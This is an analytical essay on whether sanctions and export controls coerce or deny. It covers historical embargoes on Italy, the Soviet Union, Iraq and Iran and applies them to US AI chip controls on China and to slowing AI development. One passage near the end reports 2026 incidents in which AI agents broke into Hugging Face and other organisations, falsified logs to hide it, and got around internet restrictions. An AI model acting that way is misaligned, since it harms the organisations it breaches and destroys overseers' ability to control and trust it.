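The success rates above leave out most of the cases in which a threat was enough. Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, points out that sanctions hurt both sides, so a target that expects to give in eventually does better to give in before they start. Some made-up numbers show how much this can matter. A government threatens 100 others:

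- 60 give in at once.
- 10 refuse, and the sender drops the matter.
- 30 refuse, and the sender imposes sanctions. Six of these later give in.

A researcher who studies only the sanctions that were imposed will find 6 successes in 30, or 20 percent. If threats are counted too, economic pressure worked in 66 of 100 cases.

Threats over military matters are hard to count because governments usually keep them secret, and only five of the cases in Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott's data ended at the threat stage. Drezner therefore used American disputes over trade barriers, labour standards and environmental protection, where US law requires officials to make threats publicly.

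| Type of dispute | Success when the US only threatened | Success when the US imposed sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Trade | 40 of 71 (56%) | 5 of 15 (33%) |
| Labour standards | 15 of 26 (58%) | 0 of 7 |
| Environment | 35 of 38 (92%) | 20 of 38 (53%) |
| All | 90 of 135 (67%) | 25 of 60 (42%) |

The gap in trade disputes could be due to chance, but the other two gaps are probably too large for that. It's less clear how far these results apply to military disputes, since changing a rule on fishing nets is much easier than giving up a weapon. Drezner answers that higher stakes would make both threats and sanctions succeed less often, but threats should still work better.

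Drezner's finding makes sanctions in general look more useful, but it also suggests that a sanction already in force for years is less likely to work, because most targets that would give in easily have done so by then. His model predicts a long deadlock when two rivals expect further conflict and can't divide what they are arguing about.

*Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) describes TIES, a larger collection of cases that was designed to include threats. In 567 of its 1,412 cases (40 percent), the sender never went beyond a threat. Nearly half of all the cases are purely about trade, so the overall success rate is a poor guide to military disputes unless researchers exclude the trade cases. Cases with a known end lasted 2.4 years on average, and the chip controls have already lasted four.

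Earlier studies disagreed about which conditions help sanctions succeed, so *Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness* (Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues, 2013) tested them using the TIES sanctions dataset. According to *Using the Carrot as the Stick*, that study found that threats of severe costs work far better than other threats. The bargaining condition also predicts this.

The Global Sanctions Database has more cases but doesn't record threats, so it can't correct for threats that worked. Yalcin, Felbermayr and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Sanctions Data Base*, count 1,547 cases from 1950 to 2023. They also find that the sanctions imposed after Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine reduced its trade with the countries that imposed them by about 24 percent relative to its trade with other countries, which they call a relatively small effect. Trading with China, India and Turkey also became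 cheaper for Russia, perhaps by enough to cancel out the loss.

Even a large coalition may struggle to increase the economic harm a government suffers for refusing its demands if outside countries are willing to trade with that government. China has fewer alternative suppliers of advanced chips than Russia had of ordinary goods, because no country outside the American-led group makes comparable chips.

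### Governments that never become targets

Sanctions may also influence governments that nobody has threatened by name. Nicholas Miller, a political scientist, made this argument about nuclear weapons in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014). In the late 1970s, Congress passed laws that cut off American aid to countries trading in certain nuclear technology, and the United States began to impose sanctions regularly. Miller found that the sanctions rarely stopped a weapons programme already under way, but that countries that depended heavily on the United States became less likely to start one. The governments that still went ahead were mostly isolated and had little to lose, which is why the sanctions imposed on them so often failed.

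TIES can't measure this kind of success. Morgan and colleagues explain that the United States has a standing threat against every country that might test a nuclear device or sponsor terrorists. They left out almost all such threats, because counting every country that complies as a success would make threats look far too effective. Miller faces a similar difficulty, because he has to show that a country would have started a programme without the threat. To do so, he statistically compared countries that depended on the United States to different degrees, before and after the policy changed, and studied the South Korean and Taiwanese programmes in detail.

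Chip controls could deter other countries in the same way if those countries knew what to avoid. The nuclear laws specified what conduct would end a government's aid, so a government could avoid that conduct. The main chip controls apply to China and other countries under an American arms embargo, and another government can't easily tell what would get it added to that group. The November 2026 rule is closer to the nuclear laws because it warns governments that they may lose access to chips if they tolerate evasion. Malaysia seized 72 servers in June, before that rule, but it may already have been worried about losing access.

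Other governments could also draw the opposite lesson. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* warns that if the supply of American goods looks as if it could be cut off arbitrarily, countries will design those goods out of their supply chains. The deterrence Miller describes works best on countries that depend on the United States, so each country that removes American goods becomes harder to deter.

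### What China would have to do

If a control has no demand attached and China faces it whatever it does, yielding does not lower China's chance of suffering it. The bargaining condition multiplies that reduction in chance, here zero, by the harm the control does. Tighter controls would therefore hurt China more without giving it any more reason to change its policy.

Pape defines a *strategic embargo* as withholding particular goods from an adversary to prevent or delay improvements in its armed forces. He excludes such embargoes from his count of sanctions because they are "not contingent, and therefore not coercive." The October 2022 rules closely match his description. His low success rate for sanctions is therefore not evidence that chip controls fail to prevent or delay military improvements, nor is Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott's higher rate evidence that the controls might coerce Beijing.

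One could read the reasons that officials gave in 2022 as a demand. CSIS quotes them as saying that China uses advanced chips to produce weapons of mass destruction, speed up military decisions and commit human rights abuses. This would probably count as a demand under TIES, which only requires the sender to identify the offending behaviour. But China would still have to guess how much it had to change. If the demand is to stop modernising its army, no chip restrictions that the United States could impose are likely to hurt China enough to make it comply.

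Export controls have probably cost China little so far relative to the size of its economy. The graphics cards that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered in 2026 have a list price of about $35 billion, or roughly 0.2 percent of China's yearly output. Losing access to chips can cost an economy much more than the price of the chips, especially if AI becomes as important as both governments expect. But AI's importance would also raise the value of the programme that Beijing would have to give up or limit, so a deal wouldn't necessarily be easier to reach.

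Washington has made much clearer demands of its allies. CSIS notes that the Bureau of Industry and Security claimed authority over ASML's Dutch lithography machines until the Dutch government adopted comparable controls. The Dutch knew that adopting them would end the American claim. They may also have shared American concerns about China, so pressure wasn't necessarily their only reason for acting.

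Companies face clear demands too. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger model how a powerful country divides its pressure between foreign governments and foreign firms. A Chinese company that wants H200s must screen its own customers, and a data centre in Singapore must identify its tenants. Meeting these demands costs little compared with the value of the chips. The bargaining condition therefore predicts that many firms will comply, but none of the demands requires Beijing to change its military or AI policy.

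### Whether Beijing could trust an offer

Washington could still attach a demand to the controls now, but Beijing would have to believe that Washington would keep its side of the deal. According to CSIS, American governments used to adjust export controls only when the adversary's behaviour, the technology or the threat changed, and never as a concession in negotiations. In 2025, however, Washington agreed to allow sales of the H20 as part of a deal over rare earths. So Beijing has seen Washington relax a control in return for minerals, but not in return for military restraint.

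That deal also gave Beijing reason to doubt American promises. CSIS says the United States had at least implicitly promised to hold back new controls, but three months later it issued the affiliates rule. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) describes American policy as inconsistent, with the president loosening controls on some chips while Congress pushed to tighten them.

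The Bureau of Industry and Security has also been adding Chinese companies to the Entity List much faster. CSIS counts an average of 10 a year from 2014 to 2018, 50 a year from 2019 to 2022, 154 in 2023 and 264 in 2024. Washington listed many of them for helping Russia evade sanctions, which a company could stop doing. But to Beijing, the trend must look like a policy that will keep tightening.

If Beijing thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the controls would return within a few years of a deal, it can expect the deal to spare it only about 40 percent of the harm they cause. It may also be unable to recover what it gave up. Such distrust may be one reason Beijing kept out most of the H200s.

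### What Beijing has changed

China's clearest concession was on the inspections that Washington demanded in October 2022. American officials set a deadline, China's commerce ministry allowed the inspections, and in December the US removed about two dozen Chinese companies from its list of buyers it couldn't verify. The demand was specific, Beijing could meet it without giving up much, and the reward came quickly. This is a fair example of successful coercion, though Beijing changed its treatment of inspectors and not its military or AI policy.

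A better-known possible case of economic pressure working is the agreement between Xi Jinping and President Biden in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. American officials had been urging China to make this commitment. But they hadn't offered to relax the chip controls in return, and they tightened the controls about two weeks after the agreement. By Pape's test, the more credible explanation is that China gave up very little by making the promise, which probably suited it anyway.

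Most of the changes that researchers link to the controls went against what Washington wanted. CSIS finds that the controls united Chinese officials, companies and research institutes that had been less committed to replacing American technology. When Washington blocked exports of chip design software for a few weeks in 2025, Beijing moved funding to Chinese suppliers, and it kept up the effort after the ban ended. China has also built an export control system closely modelled on the American one. CSIS names no military or AI policy that Beijing gave up because of the controls, but it was studying the spread of export controls, not looking for such concessions.

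Beijing seems unlikely to have conceded anything in private, though Drezner notes that both sides often have reasons to keep a successful threat secret. Washington would have had to reward the concession for the bargain to hold, and the publicly known relaxations of the controls have been tied to trade, revenue or the age of the chips.

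## Embargo or military force in Italy, the Soviet Union, Iraq and Iran

Average success rates don't show how long a government should wait before it gives up on an embargo and uses force, or whether the embargo itself makes war more likely. Western governments faced those questions over Italy in 1935, Iraq in 1990 and Iran in 2026. They never fought the Soviet Union directly, but they tried for 45 years to keep advanced technology from it, and people on both sides of the argument over chip controls cite that embargo as a precedent.

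### Italy and the missing oil embargo

Italy invaded Ethiopia on 3 October 1935. Both countries belonged to the League of Nations, whose members had promised to cut off trade with any member that started an aggressive war. Fifty-two countries joined the sanctions on Italy, which took effect on 18 November.

According to Ristuccia's *1935 Sanctions Against Italy*, League of Nations members stopped selling Italy arms, lending it money and buying its goods, and they withheld some other materials useful in war. But they kept selling it oil, coal, pig iron and steel, and they left the Suez Canal open, though Italian ships were using it to supply an army of nearly 390,000 troops in the colonies next to Ethiopia. Britain and France held back because they feared provoking Mussolini into a war with them and still hoped to negotiate, according to Mulder's 2022 New Statesman article, *The economic weapon*.

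The two governments wanted to drain Italy's foreign reserves until Mussolini could no longer afford the war. According to a CIA review of Mulder's book, also called *The Economic Weapon*, League members calculated that the sanctions would hurt Italy badly before its troops reached Addis Ababa, the Ethiopian capital. They had some reason for confidence, since Mulder credits threats of a League blockade with stopping Yugoslavia in 1921 and Greece in 1925, although Pape attributes the Greek case to warships rather than economic pressure.

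Mussolini expected to win before the sanctions hurt him, and he did. His government had stockpiled raw materials and restricted the use of foreign currency, and it asked Italian women to donate their gold jewellery to be melted down. Many Italians rallied round him. His army, which used poison gas, took Addis Ababa on 5 May 1936, less than six months after the sanctions began. On 4 July, the League decided to lift the sanctions.

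Historians still disagree about whether an oil embargo would have stopped Mussolini. He apparently thought it would have. According to the memoirs of Hitler's interpreter, he told Hitler in 1938 that an embargo would have forced him out of Ethiopia "within a week". But the League's own experts reported in February 1936 that an oil embargo would take three to three and a half months to have its full effect, and only if the United States held its oil sales to Italy at their level before 1935. The United States wasn't a League member, and the Senate refused to give President Roosevelt the power to impose an oil embargo, according to The Nation's *Do Sanctions Work?*.

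If the League had banned oil sales in November with its other sanctions, the ban would have taken full effect by early March, two months before Addis Ababa fell. By the time the British foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, proposed an oil embargo on 2 March, it was too late for one to have much effect before June. Ristuccia doubts that even the earlier ban would have saved Ethiopia, because the Italian army already had enough supplies to win. He also found that oil prices in Italy rose 41 percent between June and November 1935 merely because an embargo was expected, which would have attracted American sellers. In the published version of his paper, *The 1935 Sanctions against Italy* (2006), he was less dismissive and concluded that Italy was vulnerable to an embargo that also covered the heavy products left over from refining.

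Most historians consider the League's sanctions weak, as the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Book Review* notes, but Mulder argues in his book that Germany, Italy and Japan feared them a great deal in the 1930s. The Allied blockade of the First World War had left Germans hungry, and the sanctions on Italy showed that other countries might use economic pressure again. Mulder calls the resulting mood "blockade-phobia", and he thinks it drove these governments to make their countries self-sufficient and to conquer territory that had the raw materials they lacked.

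The argument is more convincing about self-sufficiency than about conquest. Hitler had called for seizing land in eastern Europe in the 1920s, a decade before the League first imposed sanctions, so the sanctions can at most have hurried him. The wartime blockade may also have shaped that ambition, and that is harder to rule out. There is a similar disagreement over whether the American controls created Beijing's drive for self-sufficiency in chips or only sped it up.

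### The Soviet Union and CoCom

In 1949 the United States and its allies founded the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, to keep military technology from the Soviet bloc. Its members, who eventually numbered 17 and included Japan and most of NATO, met in Paris to agree on lists of goods that none of them would sell to the bloc. They kept the arrangement informal because some governments didn't want to publicize it. Because computers were an early target, ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* treats the AI chip controls as a continuation of the same strategy.

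*Hard Then, Harder Now*, by the Dartmouth political scientists Lind and Mastanduno (2025), is the most thorough comparison of the chip controls with CoCom. Lind and Mastanduno are pessimistic about the chip controls, largely because Western technology leaked to the Soviets despite CoCom. In 1982 the CIA's deputy director said that Soviet intelligence had obtained about 75 percent of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands. Around a thousand KGB officers worked worldwide to acquire such technology, some 60 of them near Silicon Valley.

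Western companies also sold banned goods knowingly. In 1987 American analysts found that some Soviet submarines had much quieter propellers than before. Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned firm, had sold the Soviets the computer-controlled milling machines needed to make these propellers. Toshiba had turned the Soviet buyers away until it learned that French firms were selling them similar machines.

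Nobody has a reliable figure for how far CoCom held the Soviet Union back. Maurice Mountain, who ran the US Defense Department's export control work, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. The department later calculated that Soviet acquisitions had cut the lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s. The two estimates for the 1970s differ by at least five years, and neither shows how much of the lead the controls created.

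The department's later figures imply that Soviet industry made about 16 years' worth of American progress in ten years. A country copying existing technology can advance that fast for a while, but the department, which wanted tighter controls, based its figures on documents from a KGB source about what the Soviets had stolen. The economist Philip Hanson, whose study Lind and Mastanduno call authoritative, said only that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military technology.

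Lind and Mastanduno think the Soviet economy did more damage than CoCom. Factory managers risked missing their production quotas if they stopped to install something new. When British exporters supplied equipment for a chemical plant, its managers made them rewrite the instruction "open valve A" to specify using both hands and making three counterclockwise turns. Soviet engineers also took so long to copy a plant that it could be out of date by the time they finished. The American Foreign Service Association's *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today* notes that scholars largely agree that economic stagnation left the Soviet Union behind but disagree about what caused it.

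CoCom's worst quarrel was over a pipeline that would carry Siberian gas to western Europe. After Poland's communist government declared martial law in December 1981, the Reagan administration banned American firms from supplying equipment for the pipeline. In June 1982 it extended the ban to their European subsidiaries and to European firms that used American technology under licence. Margaret Thatcher, Reagan's closest ally, said, "We have been deeply wounded by a friend." European governments told their companies to ignore Washington and fulfil their contracts. Reagan dropped the sanctions that November, after the embargo had left the Soviet Union almost unaffected.

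This was an attempt to use technology controls to punish Soviet conduct, but most CoCom members had agreed only to deny the Soviets military goods. A panel of the US National Academies saw the allied system as essential to denying or significantly delaying Soviet access to such goods, and complained that the United States kept straining it with controls on goods of no military importance. Similarly, the Hoover Institution thinks narrow control lists can delay China's access to particular technologies but doubts that broad ones work.

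Lind and Mastanduno expect the same quarrels over China, with more at stake. Trade with the Soviet bloc was never more than 10 percent of CoCom members' trade, whereas China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. CoCom's decisions also bound every member at once. Today the United States announces its rules before negotiating with each ally separately, and Chinese firms have used the delay to stockpile chips and lithography machines.

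Lind and Mastanduno also argue that China, unlike the Soviet Union, both obtains the technology and knows how to use it. China's ability to use it is hard to dispute, since China dominates world production of solar cells and lithium-ion batteries, industries in which it started with foreign technology. The claim that China obtains the technology depends on how many chips it gets. Lind and Mastanduno show that Chinese weapons laboratories and universities get the chips they want, but a laboratory needs far fewer than an industry does.

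### Iraq before and after the 1991 war

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990. Four days later the UN Security Council banned nearly all trade with Iraq, and by the end of the month it had authorised warships to enforce the ban. Iraq was among the countries most vulnerable to an embargo because it earned about 95 percent of its foreign exchange from oil, which left mainly through pipelines that its neighbours could close.

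By November the United States was preparing to attack, and Congress held hearings on whether to give the sanctions longer. Admiral William Crowe, who had chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff until 1989, told the Senate Armed Services Committee that if sanctions could work in 12 to 18 months instead of six, avoiding a war would be worth the wait. A week later the CIA's director, William Webster, gave testimony to a House committee that both supporters and opponents of war quoted. He said the sanctions had stopped more than 90 percent of Iraq's imports and 97 percent of its exports, but he saw no guarantee that economic hardship would make Saddam Hussein leave Kuwait. He also thought the Iraqi army could stay close to its current readiness for as long as nine months.

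President Bush's officials answered that the coalition and an army in the desert could not wait indefinitely. On 12 January 1991 the Senate rejected a resolution to keep relying on sanctions, then voted 52 to 47 to authorise force. The bombing started five days later, a little over five months after the sanctions were imposed. Iraqi troops left Kuwait at the end of February.

No one can know whether Crowe's plan would have worked, but later events count somewhat against it. Saddam endured 12 more years of sanctions, though the demands in those years threatened his hold on power more than leaving Kuwait would have. Waiting was also more dangerous than Congress knew, because Iraq had begun a crash programme in 1990 to make a nuclear bomb out of fuel from its research reactors. Inspectors learned of the programme in 1995.

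After the war, the Security Council said it would keep the sanctions in place until Iraq gave up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and let inspectors check. The United States weakened this offer in 1997, when Madeleine Albright, the secretary of state, said Washington did not agree that sanctions should end once Iraq had met its obligations on weapons. If Saddam believed her, the sanctions gave him little reason to disarm.

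Yet Iraq had disarmed. The United States invaded in 2003 to remove weapons, but its soldiers couldn't find them. Lopez and Cortright (2004) concluded that sanctions had helped destroy Iraq's military machine and its capacity to produce such weapons. The University of Notre Dame's *Iraqi sanctions worked, Kroc scholars report in Foreign Affairs* summarises their reasons: sanctions made Iraq accept inspections, got it to concede its border dispute with Kuwait, and kept out the materials it needed to rebuild.

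Some former officials agreed with them. Brent Scowcroft, national security adviser to the first President Bush, said the sanctions were meant to keep Saddam from threatening the region and that in this sense they worked (in an article reproduced by CASI, a British campaign against the sanctions). James Dobbins, an American diplomat, gave much of the credit to the programme that let Iraq sell oil under UN supervision and spend the money on food. His *'Oil for Food' Worked* (2004) argues that the programme fed Iraqis while keeping Saddam from restoring his weapons programmes.

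The sanctions didn't do this alone. Iraq had lost a war, inspectors had destroyed weapons and equipment there, and American and British aircraft patrolled much of the country and sometimes bombed it. The sanctions' effect might not have lasted either. The American team that searched Iraq after the invasion concluded that Saddam had meant to restart his programmes once the sanctions ended, and he was already earning billions of dollars from smuggling and kickbacks while they were in force.

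Before the invasion of Iraq, few people defended the sanctions. Hawks thought them too weak, while the left condemned them for the suffering of Iraqi civilians, according to In These Times' *Were Sanctions Worth the Price?* Denying a country weapons is easy to undervalue because nothing visible happens when it works. Saddam had also raised suspicion by obstructing inspectors, and American officials took the lack of evidence to mean that he was hiding the weapons well.

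### Iran's centrifuges

A bomb needs uranium that is about 90 percent uranium-235, an isotope that makes up 0.7 percent of natural uranium. Most countries raise the share with gas centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that separate the lighter uranium-235 atoms from the heavier ones. Since the 1970s, supplier countries have restricted exports of centrifuges and their parts.

These controls have a poor record. *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) examined centrifuge development in 20 countries and concluded that nearly any state can build a basic centrifuge without foreign help or controlled imports. Kemp found that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with very few people and little equipment, according to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014). He also describes a 1960s plant that could enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year, in a passage quoted in *Progress in uranium enrichment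 for weapons* (Milan, 2025). A handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build the plant in a space the size of a school cafeteria and run it on one diesel generator. In 2014 it might have cost as little as $20 million.

Kemp concludes that governments should pay more attention to why countries want the bomb. Jenkins points out in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* that American specialists have been divided over this since 1945. Many more countries have been able to enrich uranium than have built a weapon, which supports Kemp's conclusion.

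Iran bought centrifuge designs and parts from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, and later smuggled in components such as pressure sensors. Export controls made the work slower and more expensive, but by 2015 Iran had installed about 19,000 centrifuges.

In 2015 Iran made a deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. It agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent, keep a stock of at most 300 kilograms, run only about 5,000 centrifuges at its main plant and admit inspectors. In return, the other governments lifted most of their sanctions over its nuclear program. The inspectors reported that Iran was complying, but President Trump withdrew from the agreement in 2018 and restored American sanctions. Iran began exceeding the limits the following year.

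By June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. That is enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriches it further, by the inspectors' rule of thumb. Israel and the United States then bombed Iran's nuclear sites for 12 days. Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that they destroyed or badly damaged every enrichment plant except one at Isfahan, which Iran had just declared.

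The bombing also deprived outsiders of most of their knowledge of the programme. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, had been due to visit the Isfahan plant when the attacks began. It still doesn't know exactly where the plant is, according to Diario de Pernambuco's *Relatório da AIEA revela preocupação com as instalações nucleares do Irã* (2026), or what has become of the 440 kilograms. Iran says inspections can't resume while the United States threatens to attack it, as JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed* reports. If Kemp is right about how small an enrichment plant can be, bombing the known plants gives little assurance unless inspectors can look for others.

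A second, longer war began on 28 February 2026. After a ceasefire in April, the US Navy blockaded Iran's ports because Iran had closed the Strait of Hormuz, which carries about a fifth of the world's oil. Washington suspended the blockade in June for a 60-day negotiation over the strait, sanctions and the nuclear programme, described in Arab News' *Can the US force Iran into a deal through economic pressure alone?* (2026). Fighting and the blockade both resumed in July.

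The blockade has badly damaged Iran's economy. Iran's crude exports have fallen almost to zero, and American officials put its losses at more than $33 billion, according to International Business Times' *Trump's 'Ironclad' Blockade Has Cost Iran Over $33 Billion, U.S. Says* (2026). The Times of Israel's *‘Break the blockade’* reports that consumer prices rose by 85.8 percent in the year to November. In mid-November Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that the economic pain had made further military action unnecessary.

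Iran has not given up its uranium, however. It has offered to reopen the strait within two days if the United States ends the war and the blockade, lifts oil sanctions and releases Iranian money, but it wants to postpone nuclear talks. The columnist Al-Sharif writes in *Trump’s ‘no war, no peace’ strategy on Iran has run its course* that Iran's parliament took up a bill to leave the treaty that bars it from having nuclear weapons. He thinks the blockade is strengthening the hard-liners who oppose negotiating.

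Washington has also left its terms unclear. Trump said on 1 December that he no longer wanted any peace deal, according to the Russian magazine *Expert*. Yet El Destape's *Trump amenaza con un nuevo bombardeo contra Irán y recrudece el conflicto* reports that he threatened to resume bombing from January 2027 unless the two sides reach a deal. Iranian officials are threatening to break the blockade by force. Trita Parsi of the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favours military restraint, told the news agency AFP, in a report carried by The Times of Israel, that this could work but could also lead to a wider war.

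### What the cases suggest about embargoes and war

| Case | Goal | Coalition | Time allowed | Use of force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, 1935–36 | End an invasion | 52 countries, without the US | Under 8 months | None by the League |
| Soviet Union, 1949–94 | Delay military technology | Up to 17 Western allies | 45 years | No direct war |
| Iraq, 1990–91 | Free Kuwait | Nearly the whole UN | Just over 5 months | Naval blockade, then war |
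| Iraq, 1991–2003 | Disarm Iraq | The UN, with growing evasion | 12 years | Air strikes, then invasion |
| Iran, 2006–15 | Limit enrichment | The UN, including Russia and China | Nearly 9 years | Sabotage and threats |
| Iran, April–December 2026 | Reopen Hormuz, remove uranium | Mainly the US | Nearly 8 months, with a break | Naval blockade and air strikes |

Coercion worked best in the 2015 negotiations with Iran. The demands were specific, Iran's main trading partners supported the sanctions, and Iran got relief when it complied. The agreement is also a warning to anyone who wants to trade chips for Chinese concessions, because the United States left it while Iran was still complying, and China was a party to it.

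Denial seems to have worked best in Iraq, where inspectors could see what the sanctions were achieving. CoCom had no inspectors in the Soviet Union, and Western governments did not learn how badly their controls had leaked until a KGB source told them. The chip controls are much closer to CoCom in this respect, since American officials can visit some Chinese buyers but nobody counts the chips in China's data centres.

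An embargo can replace a war, postpone one or help a government prepare for one. The League chose sanctions to avoid fighting Italy. It did avoid a war, but Ethiopia lost its independence. In 1990 the sanctions on Iraq gave the United States five months to move half a million troops to the Gulf. By 2003 sanctions had removed the main justification for invading Iraq, but American leaders didn't believe they had, and the United States invaded anyway. The blockade of Iran is an act of war that American officials defend as an alternative to more bombing.

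Four cases can't show whether embargoes generally make war more likely. Governments mostly impose them on countries they already consider dangerous, so wars would often follow embargoes even if the embargoes did nothing to cause them. The Soviet case does show that two hostile powers can go decades under a technology embargo without fighting a war against each other. But both had nuclear weapons, and the embargo never threatened to halt the Soviet economy the way the 1941 oil embargo threatened to halt Japan's navy.

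### Why chips resemble centrifuges more than oil

An army burns oil, so a complete oil embargo can stop it within months, once its stocks run out. Chips keep working for years. If all sales to China stopped tomorrow, Chinese companies could still train and run models on the chips they have, and would fall behind only as American companies added more. Beijing therefore has more time to respond, and less reason to panic, than Mussolini would have had under an oil embargo. High-bandwidth memory is an exception. Huawei uses up its stockpile as it makes chips, so a cutoff can halt production once the stockpile runs out.

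Oil and chip embargoes also have different weaknesses. Many countries sell oil, so an oil embargo depends mostly on getting every producer to join, which was the League's problem with the United States. A navy can find and stop the large tankers that carry the oil. Only a few firms make advanced chips, but a smuggler can carry them in a suitcase, so a chip embargo depends mostly on tracing the chips after they are sold.

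Centrifuges are a closer comparison because, like chips, they last for years, and a government can buy them through front companies or learn to make them. Both kinds of control therefore have to cover parts, tools and expertise as well as the finished product. But the two technologies differ in scale, so chip controls may not fail in the way Kemp found that centrifuge controls did. No country has yet built a competitive AI chip industry with a handful of engineers and $20 million. A useful centrifuge plant can run on one diesel generator, while the H200s that were in Hong Kong in November would have needed about 840 megawatts.

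Nuclear weapons and AI chips also differ in how fast the technology improves. A centrifuge design from the 1960s still makes bomb material, and Kemp observes that nuclear weapons technology has not advanced while more and more countries have become able to master it. AI chips improve every year, so a country that learns to make today's best chip in 2030 will still be behind if the leaders have kept improving theirs. This helps controls meant to preserve a lead, but it helps much less if the aim is to keep China from ever reaching a particular capability, such as a model that can break into a well-defended network. Once such a model exists, the computing needed to match it falls each year as methods improve, and a Chinese model that matched it would be just as dangerous if someone else had a better one.

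## Whether chip controls make it easier to slow AI development

A lead of some months over China could let the United States be more careful. Scher and Thiergart (2024) write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that if strong chip controls and very strong security around model weights preserve the American lead, the United States could restrain AI through domestic rules alone, without fearing that another country would build the dangerous systems first. They expect this to hold "at least in the short term". The lead matters because a country that slows down alone risks falling behind its rivals, as Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window*. Both papers come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley group whose researchers think advanced AI could cause human extinction.

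The argument needs four things to be true:

- The controls lengthen the American lead.
- American companies or the US government spend part of the lead on caution.
- China doesn't respond by racing harder.
- Competition among American companies doesn't use up the extra time.

### How much time there is to spend

In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that he thought well-enforced chip controls could keep democracies one or two years ahead in AI. He thought they could use part of that time to learn what goes on inside AI models before building much more powerful ones.

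Three months earlier, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, he had defended the controls for another reason. He expected AI smarter than almost all people to require millions of chips and to arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China couldn't get the chips, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a while. He thought even a temporary lead might become permanent, because AI could help build better AI. This is hard to reconcile with his later argument, because a government that believes the winner will stay ahead for good has a strong reason to hurry.

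The measured lead is four to eight months on most tests, much shorter than a year or two, and the controls may account for six weeks to four months of it. A few months can still matter if the leader insists on keeping a minimum lead. If the United States is seven months ahead and won't let its lead fall below four, it can pause for three months. If the controls provided four of the seven months, the lead without them would be three months and no pause would be possible. If they provided only six weeks, the United States could still pause for six weeks without them.

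A three-month pause might also shorten the lead by less than three months. Chinese developers learn from American research and train on the answers of American models, so they would improve more slowly if American companies stopped publishing research and releasing models. Theft could shorten the lead by far more. Barnett notes that the weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone who steals a model's weights gets the trained model without needing the chips used to train it, so chip controls can't protect a lead if the companies don't protect their weights.

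### Who has slowed down, and why

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which governs how the company handles dangerous models, used to promise a pause in development whenever safeguards were inadequate. The company dropped that promise in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that, under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

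Chip controls make this condition easier to meet when the competitor is Chinese, but they don't hold back OpenAI or Google. In early September 2026, the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI were tied on the Artificial Analysis index. If American competitors count, Anthropic would have had no significant lead that month, however far behind the Chinese companies were.

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work in 2026 after accidents. In July, nearly 700 agents (AI systems that act on their own) built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide it, as VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* recounts. OpenAI later put a two-week pause on part of the training that prepares its latest models for release, and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. Anthropic disclosed that its models had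 breached three organisations, and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, OpenAI paused most work on its most capable models after an agent got around its internet restrictions, according to the Press Trust of India.

These pauses show that companies will stop some work when they lose control of a model. They are weak evidence that a longer lead over China makes companies more cautious, because accidents prompted the pauses. The August pauses were also short enough to fit within a lead of even two or three months.

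In his September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed that the industry needed to pace itself. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. Two of the industry's closest competitors are asking for coordination, so they probably see each other, and not only China, as an obstacle to slowing down.

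The US government could remove that obstacle with a rule that slowed every American company equally, as Scher and Thiergart have in mind, but the White House doesn't want one. In September, President Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued that keeping American laboratories ahead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, as reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. If he is right, giving up any of the lead to slow down would make the country less safe. The weakest part of the argument so far is the assumption that somebody will use the lead to slow down.

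### Whether China races harder

Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman argued in *Foreign Affairs* in January 2026 that the right policy depends on whether AI will accelerate towards superintelligence or level off. If it accelerates, they would tighten controls on every layer of the chip supply chain "to the limits of enforceability," as Brookings quotes them, because they think China is already racing at full speed. If they are right about China's speed, tighter controls can't make China race harder.

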